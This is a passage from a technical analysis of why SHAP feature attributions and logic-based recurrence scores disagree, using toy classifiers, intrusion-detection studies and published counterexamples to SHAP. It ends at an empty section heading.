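The practical consequences were clearest in a model that uses more than 200 features to predict whether a hospital will admit a patient. SHAP ranked demographic features highest, LIME the patient's main complaint, and DiCE the measurements taken at triage. A hospital checking the model for bias could reach very different conclusions depending on the tool it used.

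In *I Choose You*, Dietz, Schleicher and colleagues (2025) compared SHAP and LIME in network intrusion detection, the same field as the 5G study. They counted how many features appeared in both tools' top five with the same sign. Because correlated features give the tools several equally good answers, the researchers tried removing some features before training. On a dataset with about 70 features, cutting them to ten usually raised the overlap only slightly.

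Overlap rose slightly after the cut from 70 features to ten, but the tools agreed less relative to chance. Two random top-five lists share on average 7% of their features when there are 70 to choose from, and 50% when there are ten. The signs also have to match, which lowers both figures, but chance agreement still rises about sevenfold.

Logic-based scores can also disagree with one another. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) criticizes existing logical scores for treating all insufficient sets alike, even if one rules out many more counterexamples than another. It proposes a score that gives a feature credit for each counterexample it helps to rule out.

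Their example has three features, and every pair of them is a minimal sufficient explanation. Each feature therefore appears in two of the three explanations, a recurrence of 67%. Under the Shapley version of the new score, the third feature gets 1, the first 5/6 and the second 1/2. If all inputs are equally likely, the ordinary SHAP scores are 10/36, 7/36 and 5/36, in the same order. This shows that SHAP can disagree with recurrence but agree with another logic-based score, though one example doesn't show how often that happens.

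### Number of features, model and metric

RBO usually falls as the number of features rises. Yu and colleagues report an RBO of 0.66 and 0.63 for the two datasets with eight features and 0.44 for the one with 15. But the RBO expected by chance falls too, so the decline may come from the metric. Tau's chance level doesn't depend on the number of features, and tau doesn't fall in these results. It is 0.27 and 0.12 for the datasets with 14 and 15 features, and 0.07 and −0.10 for those with eight.

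Pawar and colleagues found lower tau with more features. For sufficiency, tau fell from 0.67 with seven features to 0.46 with 13 and 0.33 with 24. The comparison covers only three datasets, so another difference between them could explain the trend. Dietz and colleagues found nearly perfect overlap between SHAP and LIME on a dataset with 35 features, and suspect that a few highly informative features were responsible. Agreement may depend more on how information is spread across the features than on their number.

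The effect of the model is harder to isolate. Létoffé and colleagues used decision trees on two of the smallest datasets, boosted trees on three large ones and a neural network only on MNIST. They also used a less exact version of SHAP for the larger datasets. The fall in RBO from iris to MNIST could therefore come from the features, the model or the sampling. Dietz and colleagues trained a random forest and a neural network on the same data and found a similar range of agreement for SHAP and LIME with both models. None of these experiments makes the same comparison using recurrence, since Yu and colleagues used logistic regression and boosted trees on different data.

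The choice of metric can reverse the conclusion about which datasets show good agreement. Tau and RBO have a rank correlation of −0.48 across the 11 tables of Yu and colleagues, so datasets that score high on one tend to score low on the other. The liver-disorder dataset, for example, ties for the highest RBO but has the second-lowest tau. Manhattan error also conflicts with tau. SHAP is closest to recurrence by tau on the australian dataset, which has one of the largest Manhattan errors, and closest by Manhattan error on the cars dataset, where tau is negative.

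## Can the two diverge when neither is wrong?

Agreement was near zero even for Yu and colleagues' logistic regression models, whose margin is only a weighted sum. With models that simple, a mismatch doesn't have to come from a mistake in either method, because SHAP and recurrence differ in what they measure:

| | SHAP, as people usually run it | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Output explained | the margin | the class |
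| What makes a feature important | it changes the expected output on average | the guarantee fails without it |
| Comparison | background data | every input in feature space |
| Result for a feature | a signed amount | membership in some share of the explanations |

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this kind of mismatch "disagreement without error". In their example, a model multiplies two features that both equal 1, and the credit each feature gets depends on which input is used for comparison, though both answers are correct for their own comparison. If both features are 0 in the comparison input, each gets half the credit, but if only the second is 0, it gets all the credit because nothing else has changed.

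### A small weight that decides the class

Suppose an alert fires when

10x1 + 10x2 + x3 ≥ 21

and all three inputs are 1. The sum is exactly 21, so switching off any one input stops the alert. The only minimal explanation is {x1, x2, x3}, and every input has a recurrence of 100%.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) derives the SHAP formula for linear models step by step. If each input is independently on half the time, the formula gives scores of 5, 5 and 0.5. SHAP therefore gives x3 a tenth of the credit it gives each of the other inputs, while recurrence ranks all three equally.

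If SHAP explains the decision instead, with 1 for an alert and 0 for none, the expected output is 1/8 when no input is known. It doubles with each input revealed, to 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The three inputs now play identical roles, so each receives a third of the 7/8 rise, or 7/24. The divergence disappears, although the model, the alert and the background are unchanged.

Explaining the probability gives a result in between. In the middle row of the table, the log odds are the sum minus 20.5, which leaves the decision unchanged.

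| Output explained | x1 | x2 | x3 | Ratio of x1 to x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Probability | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.071 | 3 |
| Decision | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.292 | 1 |

The same thing happens in fitted models. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) rescaled TreeExplainer's log-odds scores to probabilities, and the order of the important features changed. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) compares log odds, probability and a yes-or-no decision. On the log-odds scale, a feature's score depends only on its own coefficient, mean and value. On the other two scales it also depends on the values of the other features and on the overall variance, so both the top feature and the sign of a score can change. When the overall variance is low, the disagreement between log odds and probability disappears.

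The example puts the alert exactly on the threshold, which is rare, but the effect doesn't depend on that. If we add a fourth input with a weight of 10 and leave the threshold at 21, the sum is 31 and no single input can stop the alert. Any three of the four inputs are enough to guarantee it, and no two are, so there are four minimal explanations and each input is in three of them. The light input has the same recurrence as the heavy ones, 75%, but its SHAP score on the margin is still 0.5, compared with 5 for each heavy input. When SHAP is applied to the decision instead of the margin, all four inputs score 11/64.

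### A possible cause of the 5G pattern

*Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* compared SHAP scores, which must be on the log-odds scale, with logical explanations of the class. Features with near-zero scores and high recurrence, such as the total byte count in SYN scans, could therefore resemble the light input. Each might shift the log odds very little but often be the last feature needed to guarantee the class.

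Nobody has shown that this is what happened. The study didn't run SHAP on the decision, which would have tested this directly. TreeExplainer is inconvenient for that test because the standard outputs in the SHAP documentation are the raw score, the probability and the log loss, not the decision. A researcher could instead use KernelSHAP, which is slower but only needs to query the model.

Small shifts cannot explain every divergence. Changing a feature that is in every minimal explanation of an alert can flip the class on its own. If the alert's margin is 6, some value of that feature must lower the margin by at least 6, which is a large effect. If such a feature has a near-zero SHAP score, the most likely cause is that the background data rarely contain the values that would flip the class.

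### Average effects and guarantees

Suppose a detector raises an alert when a flow is not a ping and shows at least one of two warning signs. In the background data, 99% of flows are not pings, each sign appears in 1% of flows, and the three features are independent. A flow that is not a ping and shows both signs has two minimal explanations, each combining "not a ping" with one of the signs.

| Feature | Recurrence | SHAP score on the decision |
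|---|---|---|
| Not a ping | 100% | 0.007 |
| Warning sign 1 | 50% | 0.487 |
| Warning sign 2 | 50% | 0.487 |

The rankings are reversed here even though SHAP already explains the decision. Knowing that a flow is not a ping adds almost no information, but the alert isn't guaranteed without that fact. The ping indicator in the 5G study may well be a real example, since it has high recurrence and a low SHAP score for slow-rate attacks.

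Watson and colleagues prove that when SHAP explains a yes-or-no decision, the value it assigns to a set of features is the probability that the set is sufficient, meaning the share of inputs matching on those features that get the same class. A feature's SHAP score is its average contribution to that probability. A minimal sufficient explanation requires the probability to be exactly 1, assuming that every input has some chance of occurring.

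Their own method lets the user choose a lower requirement. In the ping example, either warning sign alone preserves the alert with 99% probability. If 95% is enough, each sign by itself is a minimal set, and "not a ping" appears in neither. Recurrence over these sets would be 50% for each sign and zero for the ping indicator, the same order as SHAP, so the reversal comes entirely from requiring the last 1%.

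SHAP and recurrence also use different sets of features. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that once a set is sufficient to guarantee the prediction, adding another feature can't change the expected decision, so SHAP scores come entirely from adding features to sets that are not yet sufficient. Recurrence counts only minimal sufficient sets. When SHAP explains the margin instead of the decision, sufficient sets also contribute to the scores. In the four-input rule, the three heavy inputs guarantee the alert, but adding the light one still raises the expected sum by 0.5.

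### Substitutes

The two warning signs are substitutes because either is enough to trigger the alert. If any one of k features is enough for the prediction, there are k minimal explanations with one feature each, so each feature has a recurrence of 1/k, or 50% for two substitutes and 10% for ten. A chart limited to features with recurrence above 80%, like some of those in the 5G study, would leave out all ten, even though each guarantees the alert by itself.

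SHAP scores substitutes differently depending on which output it explains. Suppose the alert has k inputs, each on half the time, and fires when 10 times the number of active inputs is at least 10. When all k inputs are active, each scores 5 on the margin, whatever k is. On the decision, each scores 1/(k × 2^k), which is 1/8 for two inputs but about 0.0001 for ten, because with ten inputs the alert nearly always fires anyway.

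If a prediction needs any m of k interchangeable features, each has a recurrence of m/k. Low recurrence can therefore mean that a feature has many substitutes, so it is a poor measure of the feature's strength. When one feature is enough (m = 1), counting contrastive explanations instead would remove this dilution. The prediction then changes only if all k features are switched off together, so each appears in 100% of the contrastive explanations.

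In the results for PFCP, the 5G dataset about session commands, three features seem to substitute for one another. The longest gap between packets, the spread of the gaps and the rate of packets sent back each appeared in roughly a third of the explanations, as we would expect if most explanations included exactly one of the three. Other patterns could produce the same percentages, but counting how often the three appear together would show whether they are substitutes.

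Kumar and colleagues use substitutes to argue that SHAP doesn't match the way people explain things. Their example, quoted from Tim Miller's 2019 survey of research on explanation, is a beetle species that grows long wings if it is kept at certain temperatures and has either of two mutations. Miller uses it to illustrate the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument for preferring necessary causes to sufficient ones. By that standard, the temperature is the better explanation because long wings can't occur without it, while either mutation could stand in for the other. The temperature also has the higher recurrence, at 100% compared with 50% for each mutation.

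SHAP can also agree with the logic-based explanation. The beetle example has the same form as the toy function x1 AND (x2 OR x3), with temperature as x1 and the mutations as x2 and x3, and SHAP scored x1 at 11/24 and the others at 1/12 each. But if every beetle in the background data lives at the right temperature, temperature scores zero and the mutations share all the credit. That is also a sensible answer for a breeder who wants to know why this beetle differs from the others in the same tank.

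### Three variants of SHAP

Features in real data are rarely independent, and researchers have three main ways to compute the expected output when only the features in a set S are known:

- *Interventional* SHAP keeps S at the instance's values and takes the other features from the background data, whether or not the combination makes sense.
- *Conditional* SHAP averages only over inputs that match the instance on S, so known features also carry information about unknown ones.
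- *Path-dependent* SHAP, which exists only for trees, is TreeExplainer's method of weighting the branches at unknown features by their training counts.

Interventional and conditional SHAP give the same scores when the features are independent. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that path-dependent SHAP also matches interventional SHAP in that case. When the features are not independent, path-dependent SHAP scores depend on how the tree is built as well as on the function it computes.

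A small case makes this visible. An alert fires when x1 and x2 are both on. Of 100 training flows, 40 have both on, 40 have neither, 10 have only x1 and 10 have only x2. One tree tests x1 first and then x2, and another tests them in the opposite order, but they give the same answer for every input. These are the SHAP scores for a flow with both inputs on:

| Variant | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.30 | 0.30 |
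| Conditional | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests x1 first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests x2 first | 0.15 | 0.45 |

In the first tree, if only x1 is known, the counts below the first split correctly show that x2 is on in 80% of the matching flows. If only x2 is known, the algorithm averages over the first split using all 100 flows, so it treats x1 as on half the time, when the true figure is again 80%. The correlation therefore raises x1's credit but not x2's. The only minimal explanation for both trees is {x1, x2}, so the two inputs rank equally by recurrence. An analyst could find a mismatch that doesn't come from the model's behaviour. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructs a more extreme case, in which two trees with identical predictions assign scores of opposite sign to the same feature.

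Conditional SHAP also differs from the logical method because it can credit a feature the model never uses, if that feature helps to predict one the model does use. Its supporters consider this an advantage. Suppose an alert requires two independent inputs, A and B, that are each on half the time. Each scores 3/8. If we add a column C that always equals B but that the model ignores, the formulas that Kumar and colleagues give for a duplicated feature raise A to 5/12 and give B and C 1/6 each. The minimal explanation is still {A, B}, and C is irrelevant. Interventional SHAP gives C a score of zero and leaves A and B at 3/8.

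Someone checking whether a lender discriminates through a stand-in for race, such as a postcode, may want the explanation to show indirect influence, though someone debugging the model's code probably won't. Kumar and colleagues note that counting this influence makes the result depend on which columns the analyst includes, so two fairness audits of the same function could reach different figures. Interventional SHAP avoids this, but like the logical method, it evaluates the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur.

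### The choice of background data

Kumar and colleagues describe SHAP as answering why the model gave this output rather than its average output. The average depends on the background data, so changing those data changes the question SHAP answers. A minimal explanation does not use background data.

This example reuses the rule 10x1 + 10x2 + x3 ≥ 21 with all inputs on, but x1 is now on in 98% of attacks and only 5% of harmless flows. In both kinds of traffic, x2 is on 50% of the time and x3 is on 20% of the time. Only the share of attacks in the background varies.

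| Attacks in the background | x1 | x2 | x3 | SHAP ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5 | 5 | 0.8 | x1, x2, x3 |
| 50% | 4.9 | 5 | 0.8 | x2, x1, x3 |
| 96% | 0.6 | 5 | 0.8 | x2, x3, x1 |
| 100% | 0.2 | 5 | 0.8 | x2, x3, x1 |

The one input that separates attacks from harmless traffic falls from first place to last, while every input's recurrence stays at 100%. None of the four rankings is wrong. The top row shows how the flow differs from harmless traffic, and the bottom row how it differs from other attacks.

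This matters for the 5G study because attacks make up 61% of the training examples in 5G-NIDD, 80% in PFCP and 96% in MSA, the dataset on phone signalling. The study doesn't report which background it used. According to the SHAP documentation, TreeExplainer uses the training counts stored in the trees if the user supplies no data. If the study used this default, SHAP compared each MSA alert with a background that was almost all attacks, and a feature typical of attacks in general would score low for the same reason as x1 in the table.

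The size of the scores fits this explanation. The highest score was 8.28 on 5G-NIDD, 2.91 on MSA and 1.17 on PFCP. But three datasets with three separately trained models are thin evidence, and PFCP has lower scores than MSA despite having a smaller share of attacks. Rerunning SHAP with only harmless traffic as the background would show how much of the divergence depends on the choice of background. In Pawar and colleagues' heart disease experiment, changing only the background nearly tripled SHAP's tau with sufficiency, which suggests that much of the divergence could depend on it.

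The choice of background affects some comparisons more than others. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) studies weighted naive Bayes, a classifier that adds up separate pieces of evidence for a class. In this classifier, a feature's SHAP score on the log odds is its evidence in this instance minus its average evidence. A new background changes only the average, so it shifts a feature's score by the same amount in every prediction. If one alert has a higher score for byte count than another, it will have the higher score under any background. But each feature shifts by a different amount, so the ranking of features within one alert, which agreement studies use, can change completely.

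### Signs and membership

Subtracting a feature's average contribution can also turn evidence for the predicted class into a negative SHAP score. If a feature adds 2 to the log odds of an attack but adds 3 on average across the background data, its score is −1, and a filter that keeps only positive scores would discard it. This is more likely when the background data contain many attacks, because features that indicate an attack then have high average contributions.

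*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) ranks features by absolute score and mentions an alternative, reversing all the signs when the scores add up to a negative number. This rule uses the wrong reference point, because a negative total means that the output is below the average, not necessarily below the threshold. Suppose an alert has a margin of 2 and the average margin is 3. The scores add up to −1, so the rule would reverse them and rank the features that pulled the flow away from an alert at the top. Ranking features by their support for the predicted class requires reversing the signs only when that class is the one predicted below the threshold.

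Recurrence avoids this problem, because membership in an explanation doesn't depend on how a feature's value compares with the average.

### Which differences can matching remove?

| Difference | Can matching the settings remove it? |
|---|---|
| Margin or class | Yes, if SHAP explains the decision |
| Dependence on tree structure | Yes, with interventional SHAP |
| Credit for features the model ignores | Yes, with interventional SHAP |
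| Direction of the signs | Yes, if positive scores always support the predicted class |
| Background data or every possible input | Only partly |
| Average effect or guarantee | No |
| Treatment of substitutes and of sets that aren't minimal | No, unless another index replaces recurrence |

The background can be matched only in part because SHAP needs a probability for every input, while a guarantee needs only a list of possible inputs. Huang and Marques-Silva make all inputs equally likely, which is a natural choice for yes-or-no features but ambiguous for a byte count. Spreading the inputs evenly over the number of bytes gives different SHAP scores from spreading them evenly over its logarithm, but the minimal explanations are the same either way.

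Making SHAP match the logic-based explanation also loses information. Once SHAP explains the decision in the rule with weights of 10, 10 and 1, its scores no longer show that two of the inputs move the total ten times as much as the third. An analyst who wanted to know how far the flow was from normal can no longer tell from the scores.

Some disagreement remains even after every removable difference is eliminated. One of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples is a classifier that returns x2 if x1 is on and x3 if x1 is off. When all three inputs are on, the minimal explanations are {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}, so x2 has a recurrence of 100% and the other two have 50% each. With SHAP applied to the decision and all inputs equally likely, x2 scores 3/8, x3 scores 1/8 and x1 scores zero. Learning that x1 is on raises the expected output if only x2 is known to be on, but lowers it by the same amount if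 only x3 is, because the output then no longer depends on x3. These effects cancel in x1's SHAP score, but its recurrence is still 50% because one of the two minimal explanations needs it.

The two can diverge without cancellation. The alert rule with weights of 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 has no negative effects. If SHAP explains the decision and each input is on half the time, x1 scores 0.272, x2 scores 0.100 and each lighter input scores 0.074. SHAP gives the same order when it explains the margin, but ranking the inputs by recurrence still puts x2 last.

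## When does low agreement show that SHAP misleads?

In the alert rule, every input belongs to some minimal explanation, so the SHAP and recurrence rankings differ only in how they order features that all matter. Huang, Marques-Silva and Létoffé raise a more serious objection in a series of papers from 2023 to 2026. They argue that even exact SHAP scores can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

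Their simplest case is a two-feature regression tree that returns 1 when x1 = 1, and otherwise returns 3/2 or −1/2 depending on x2. At (1,1), x1 alone guarantees the output but has a SHAP score of zero, while x2 has a score of 1/4.

### Beyond one tree

In a 2026 talk, Marques-Silva replaced the outputs 3/2 and −1/2 with 1 + 2α and 1 − 6α. The SHAP scores are then 0 for the relevant feature x1 and α for the irrelevant feature x2. The designer of the tree can set α to any nonzero value, such as 100, and x1 still scores 0.

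The score of x1 is exactly zero only by coincidence. Suppose the output is c when x1 = 1, and when x1 = 0 it is a if x2 = 0 and b if x2 = 1. The SHAP formula then gives (4c − a − 3b)/8 to x1 and (b − a)/8 to x2. The first score is zero only if c is exactly (a + 3b)/4, so a small change to the tree removes the zero. The wrong order holds over a range of values. If b is larger than a, x2 has the larger score in absolute value whenever c lies between b and the midpoint of a and b. With the original tree's values of a and b, this range is from 1/2 to 3/2.

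The problem also occurs in classifiers that return only 0 or 1. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves this for arbitrarily large numbers of features by showing how to build such classifiers. To make a relevant feature score zero, the paper generalises the classifier in which x1 selects either x2 or x3. The selecting feature now switches between two copies of any function, and its effects cancel in the same way if both copies receive the same values.

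Another method constructs functions for which SHAP ranks an irrelevant feature first. One such function returns 1 if exactly two of x1, x2 and x3 are on and x4 is also on. When all four are on, the output is 0 and the only minimal explanation is {x1, x2, x3}, so x4 is irrelevant. With all inputs equally likely, x1, x2 and x3 each have a SHAP score of −23/192, or about −0.12, while x4 has a score of 11/64, or about 0.17, the largest in absolute value.

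SHAP scores can also mislead when a model has no sudden jumps. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the counterexamples to Lipschitz-continuous regression models, whose output can change only by a limited amount per unit of change in the input. In the example that Létoffé and colleagues describe, both inputs range from 0 to 2, and the output is 1 whenever x1 = 1, whatever x2 is. At (1,1), the scores are again 0 for x1 and α for x2. Smoothness doesn't prevent this because SHAP averages over the whole range of inputs, including regions far from the instance.

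### How common are such cases?

Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 Boolean functions of four inputs at each of the 16 possible instances, with all inputs equally likely. The last row of the table comes from Marques-Silva's talk. The right-hand column shows the number of cases divided by the number of instances, which is an upper limit on the share of instances with at least one case if some instances contain more than one.

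| Case | Functions with at least one | Share of instances, at most |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 74.5% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| A relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one doesn't | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| An irrelevant feature has the highest score | 1.9% | 0.2% |

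The percentages of functions are higher than the percentages of instances because a function counts even if only one of its 16 instances has the problem. The share of instances is more informative for someone reading a single explanation, and by that measure the most striking failures are rare.

Wrong orders are more common in some larger classifiers. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, examined two published decision trees. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 19.7% of the 768 possible inputs to a tree for diagnosing meningitis, and for 16.8% of the 486 possible inputs to a textbook tree for judging ripeness. For five decision diagrams built from public datasets, the share of inputs with this error was between 11.5% and 33.3%. In Huang and Marques-Silva's earlier tests on six small benchmark classifiers, the share ranged from 3.1% to 59.4%,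 though no relevant feature in those six had a score of zero.

These figures treat every combination of inputs as equally likely, so they don't show how often a doctor would meet such a case among real patients. The proofs in *A Refutation* also don't establish how common the problem is in large models. They show that, for ten features, there are at least 65,534 functions in which a relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one doesn't. That minimum is a negligible share of the 2^1024 possible functions of ten yes-or-no features.

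### What "misleading" means

Létoffé and colleagues define scores as misleading if they don't comply with relevance, which requires a feature to score zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The counterexamples prove mathematically that SHAP can mislead in this sense. Whether it misleads in the ordinary sense depends on whether an analyst wants to know which features are relevant.

The definition of misleading scores is strict. For the classifier x1 OR x2 at (1,0), the only minimal explanation is {x1}. SHAP gives 3/8 to x1 and −1/8 to x2. This ranks the features correctly, but the scores still count as misleading because x2 is not in the explanation and should have scored zero.

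Huang and Marques-Silva offer two main arguments for relevance as the standard. The first concerns adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that change the prediction. They prove that an adversarial example with no unnecessary changes never alters an irrelevant feature. The result makes relevance easier to grasp, but it isn't independent support, because the features changed in such an example form a contrastive explanation, and irrelevant features are never part of one.

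The other argument is that SHAP doesn't do what its supporters said it would. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who helped to bring Shapley values into machine learning, wrote in 2010 that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. If "influence" means relevance, the counterexamples refute this. But the Shapley axiom behind their statement covers only features that never change the worth of any set they join. In the regression tree, x2 changes the expected output when x1 is unknown, so the axiom doesn't apply to it. Huang and Marques-Silva rely on the everyday meaning of "influence" and acknowledge that Štrumbelj and Kononenko never defined the term formally.

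For regression models, relevance also depends on how much the output must change to count as different. Létoffé and colleagues treat two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a tolerance, δ, but for the regression tree they require exact equality. If δ were 1/2, an output of 3/2 would count as the same as 1, and only the input (0,0) would give a different result. The minimal explanations at (1,1) would then be {x1} and {x2}, so x2 would be as relevant as x1. A user who accepts an error of 1/2 would have no reason to call x2 irrelevant.

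### The defence of SHAP

A natural defense of SHAP is that it explains the difference between the output and an average output. In the tree, learning that x2 = 1 raises the expected output, so x2 deserves some credit for the rise from 3/4 to 1.

Comparing (1,1) with one input at a time shows where the scores come from. For each comparison, the table lists each feature's credit, averaged over the two orders in which the features could change to their values at (1,1).

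| Comparison input | Its output | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 3/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

The zero for x1 is the average of a rise compared with (0,0) and an equal fall compared with (0,1), so an analyst who takes it to mean "no effect" will misunderstand the tree.

SHAP scores can also mislead when they are computed against a single comparison input. Compared with (0,0), x2 gets twice as much credit as x1, although changing x2 at (1,1) has no effect. Huang and Marques-Silva report that, in their initial experiments on Boolean classifiers, problems were far more common with single-input comparisons than with the usual SHAP scores.

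In a list that draws on comments about their earlier papers, they also record the objection that SHAP and relevance may simply be different measures of importance. They answer that they can't imagine a meaning for the scores that wouldn't mislead decision-makers in such cases. But SHAP scores do have such a meaning, since each is a feature's average share in moving the expected output from the base value to the actual output. It is harder to say how many people want that information. In the tree, learning x1 removes all uncertainty about the output, whereas learning x2 leaves two possible outputs. Someone who wanted to know which feature settles the result would get the wrong answer from SHAP.

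Christoph Molnar, who writes about interpretable machine learning, defends imperfect explanation methods more generally in *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, though not in reply to these counterexamples in particular. He calls the demand for flawless methods "explainability perfectionism" and accepts many of the criticisms, but mainly as guidance for future research. His position is reasonable if users know which question a method answers, but it supports reading a SHAP ranking as a list of reasons less well.

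Létoffé and colleagues quote another defence of SHAP, which cites its wide use and its part in discoveries reported in leading journals. They reply that popularity can't establish rigour, and call for a reassessment of the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. Their evidence doesn't support going that far, because a discovery that researchers later confirmed by other means doesn't depend on whether SHAP ranked the features by relevance.

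### Which counterexamples survive a fair comparison?

Part of the mismatch arises because the two methods explain different outputs, as with the margin and the class. If SHAP instead explains an indicator that is 1 when the regression tree's output is the same as at the instance and 0 otherwise, x1 scores 1/2 and x2 scores zero, so the tree is no longer a counterexample.

Marques-Silva presents this indicator as an "initial compromise" and says that it removes the problems for non-Boolean classifiers but not for Boolean ones. The first claim is too strong, because the indicator removes only the problems that come from the numerical values of the outputs. Suppose a classifier returns class A if x1 or x2 is on, and otherwise returns B or C depending on x3. At an instance with x1 on and x2 off, the indicator for class A is x1 OR x2, so x2 still scores −1/8.

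Some of the Boolean counterexamples depend on ranking features by absolute score. In the classifier that needs exactly two of x1, x2 and x3, the prediction was 0, so x4's positive score counts against that prediction. If we rank the features by their support for the predicted class, x4 drops from first place to last, below the three relevant features.

The same thing happens in the meningitis tree. For one input, the minimal explanations are {age, zone} and {age, vomiting}, where zone is the kind of area the patient lives in. Age scores 0.357, and zone and vomiting score 0.045 each. The absence of petechiae, a skin rash, scores −0.143. This irrelevant feature ranks second by absolute value, but if features are ranked by support for the predicted class, it comes last and the three relevant features take the top three places. Huang and Marques-Silva use this input as an example of misleading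 scores, but an analyst who considered the signs would not be misled about which features were relevant. Their counts also use absolute values, so they include such cases.

A relevant feature can't score zero, which is the worst failure, when every input is yes-or-no and pushes the decision in only one direction. This assumes that the inputs are independent, every combination is possible and SHAP explains the decision. A value that favours the predicted class then never makes that class less likely. A relevant feature must have such a value, and adding it to the rest of a minimal explanation raises the probability of the class to 1. Its score for the predicted class is therefore always above zero. A relevant feature can score zero only if some feature pushes in different directions depending on the others, as the switch does.

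But even in such a simple model, SHAP can rank an irrelevant feature first. Suppose an alert fires if ten conditions all hold, or if y and z both hold. The 12 inputs are independent, and each holds half the time. In one alert, the ten conditions and y hold, but z doesn't. The only minimal explanation consists of the ten conditions, so y and z are irrelevant. Applied to the decision, SHAP gives each of the ten conditions 0.092, but it gives y 0.117 and z −0.292.

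Ranking the features by absolute score puts the two irrelevant features first and second, and ranking them by support for the alert still puts y first. The score for y correctly reflects that y makes an alert more likely when z is unknown, but z was off in this case, so y played no part in setting off the alert. An analyst who used either ranking to decide what to investigate would start with an irrelevant feature. Here, SHAP misleads anyone who wants to know what triggered the alert, even though it explains the right output and its scores have the right signs.

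Low agreement doesn't by itself show that SHAP has ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. Kendall's tau-b between SHAP and recurrence is 0 for this alert, where SHAP makes that error, and 0.14 for the rule with weights of 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15, which has no irrelevant inputs. To find these errors, researchers should count the pairs in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one. This alert has 20 pairs of a relevant and an irrelevant feature, and SHAP orders ten of them wrongly when we rank by support.

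In the 5G study, SHAP's top-ranked features were all relevant, so the low scores for features such as dTtl support only the weaker claim that SHAP and recurrence weigh relevant features differently.

### Corrected SHAP scores

*The Explanation Game* argues that researchers should keep Shapley values but change the game used to compute them, as corrected SHAP scores do. If we fix the features one at a time in a random order, exactly one of them completes a set that guarantees the prediction. A feature's corrected score is the share of orders in which it completes that set.

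The table applies these scores to three of the examples.

| Example | Feature | SHAP on the model's output | SHAP on the "same output" indicator | Corrected SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression tree at (1,1) | x1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| | x2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 OR x2 at (1,0) | x1 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1 |
| | x2 | −1/8 | −1/8 | 0 |
| Ten conditions, or y and z | each condition | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.1 |
| | y | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0 |
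| | z | −0.292 | −0.292 | 0 |

Besides complying with relevance, corrected scores have two other properties that Létoffé and colleagues require of such a game:

- They don't change if someone gives the classes different numbers while keeping the predicted class distinct from the rest, which the researchers call strong value independence.
- They work for classes that are names and not numbers, which the researchers call numerical neutrality.

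They judged SHAP by compliance with relevance, so that compliance can't count as independent evidence for the correction. The other two appeal even to someone who doubts that standard.

Complying with relevance also makes corrected scores hard to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva argued in 2023 that a fast way to compute such scores would also be a fast way to decide which features are relevant, and that problem is NP-complete for an important family of Boolean circuits. Létoffé and colleagues therefore estimate the scores by sampling random orders.

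The corrected game also discards information. In the alert with ten conditions, a set that fixes nine of them is worth zero, the same as the empty set. In 2025, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva proposed a score that gives a feature credit for each counterexample it helps to rule out. This restores some of the gradation that SHAP provides. By proposing it, they effectively concede that sufficiency alone is too coarse a measure of importance.

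Low agreement can come from a peculiarity of counting minimal explanations rather than from a fault in SHAP. In the alert rule with five weights, for example, corrected scores support SHAP's ranking over the ranking by recurrence, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude from low agreement there that SHAP had failed a logical test.

### Errors of approximation

All the counterexamples so far use exact SHAP scores, so more computing power wouldn't remove them. Software that estimates the scores can add its own errors. Huang and Marques-Silva measured these errors by comparing the SHAP tool's scores with exact scores on the six small benchmark classifiers. The tool ranked all the features correctly for only 113 of 3,200 instances (3.5%). In more than 70% of instances, it ordered more than four pairs of features wrongly.

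The tool's rankings were seldom perfect, but on one dataset with ten features they were usually much better than chance. A random order would get about 22 of the 45 feature pairs wrong, while the tool got at most eight wrong in 855 of 1,024 instances. Without ties, eight errors correspond to a Kendall's tau of 0.64. These published counts don't support Marques-Silva's later summary of the results as "little to no correlation" between the exact scores and the tool's.

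If sampling error causes low agreement, agreement should rise as researchers draw more samples. If agreement stays low with exact scores, the cause must be the definitions or the settings, such as the output explained and the background data. The 5G study used TreeExplainer, which doesn't estimate scores by sampling feature orders, so this kind of sampling error can't explain its results.

### Criticisms that do not depend on relevance

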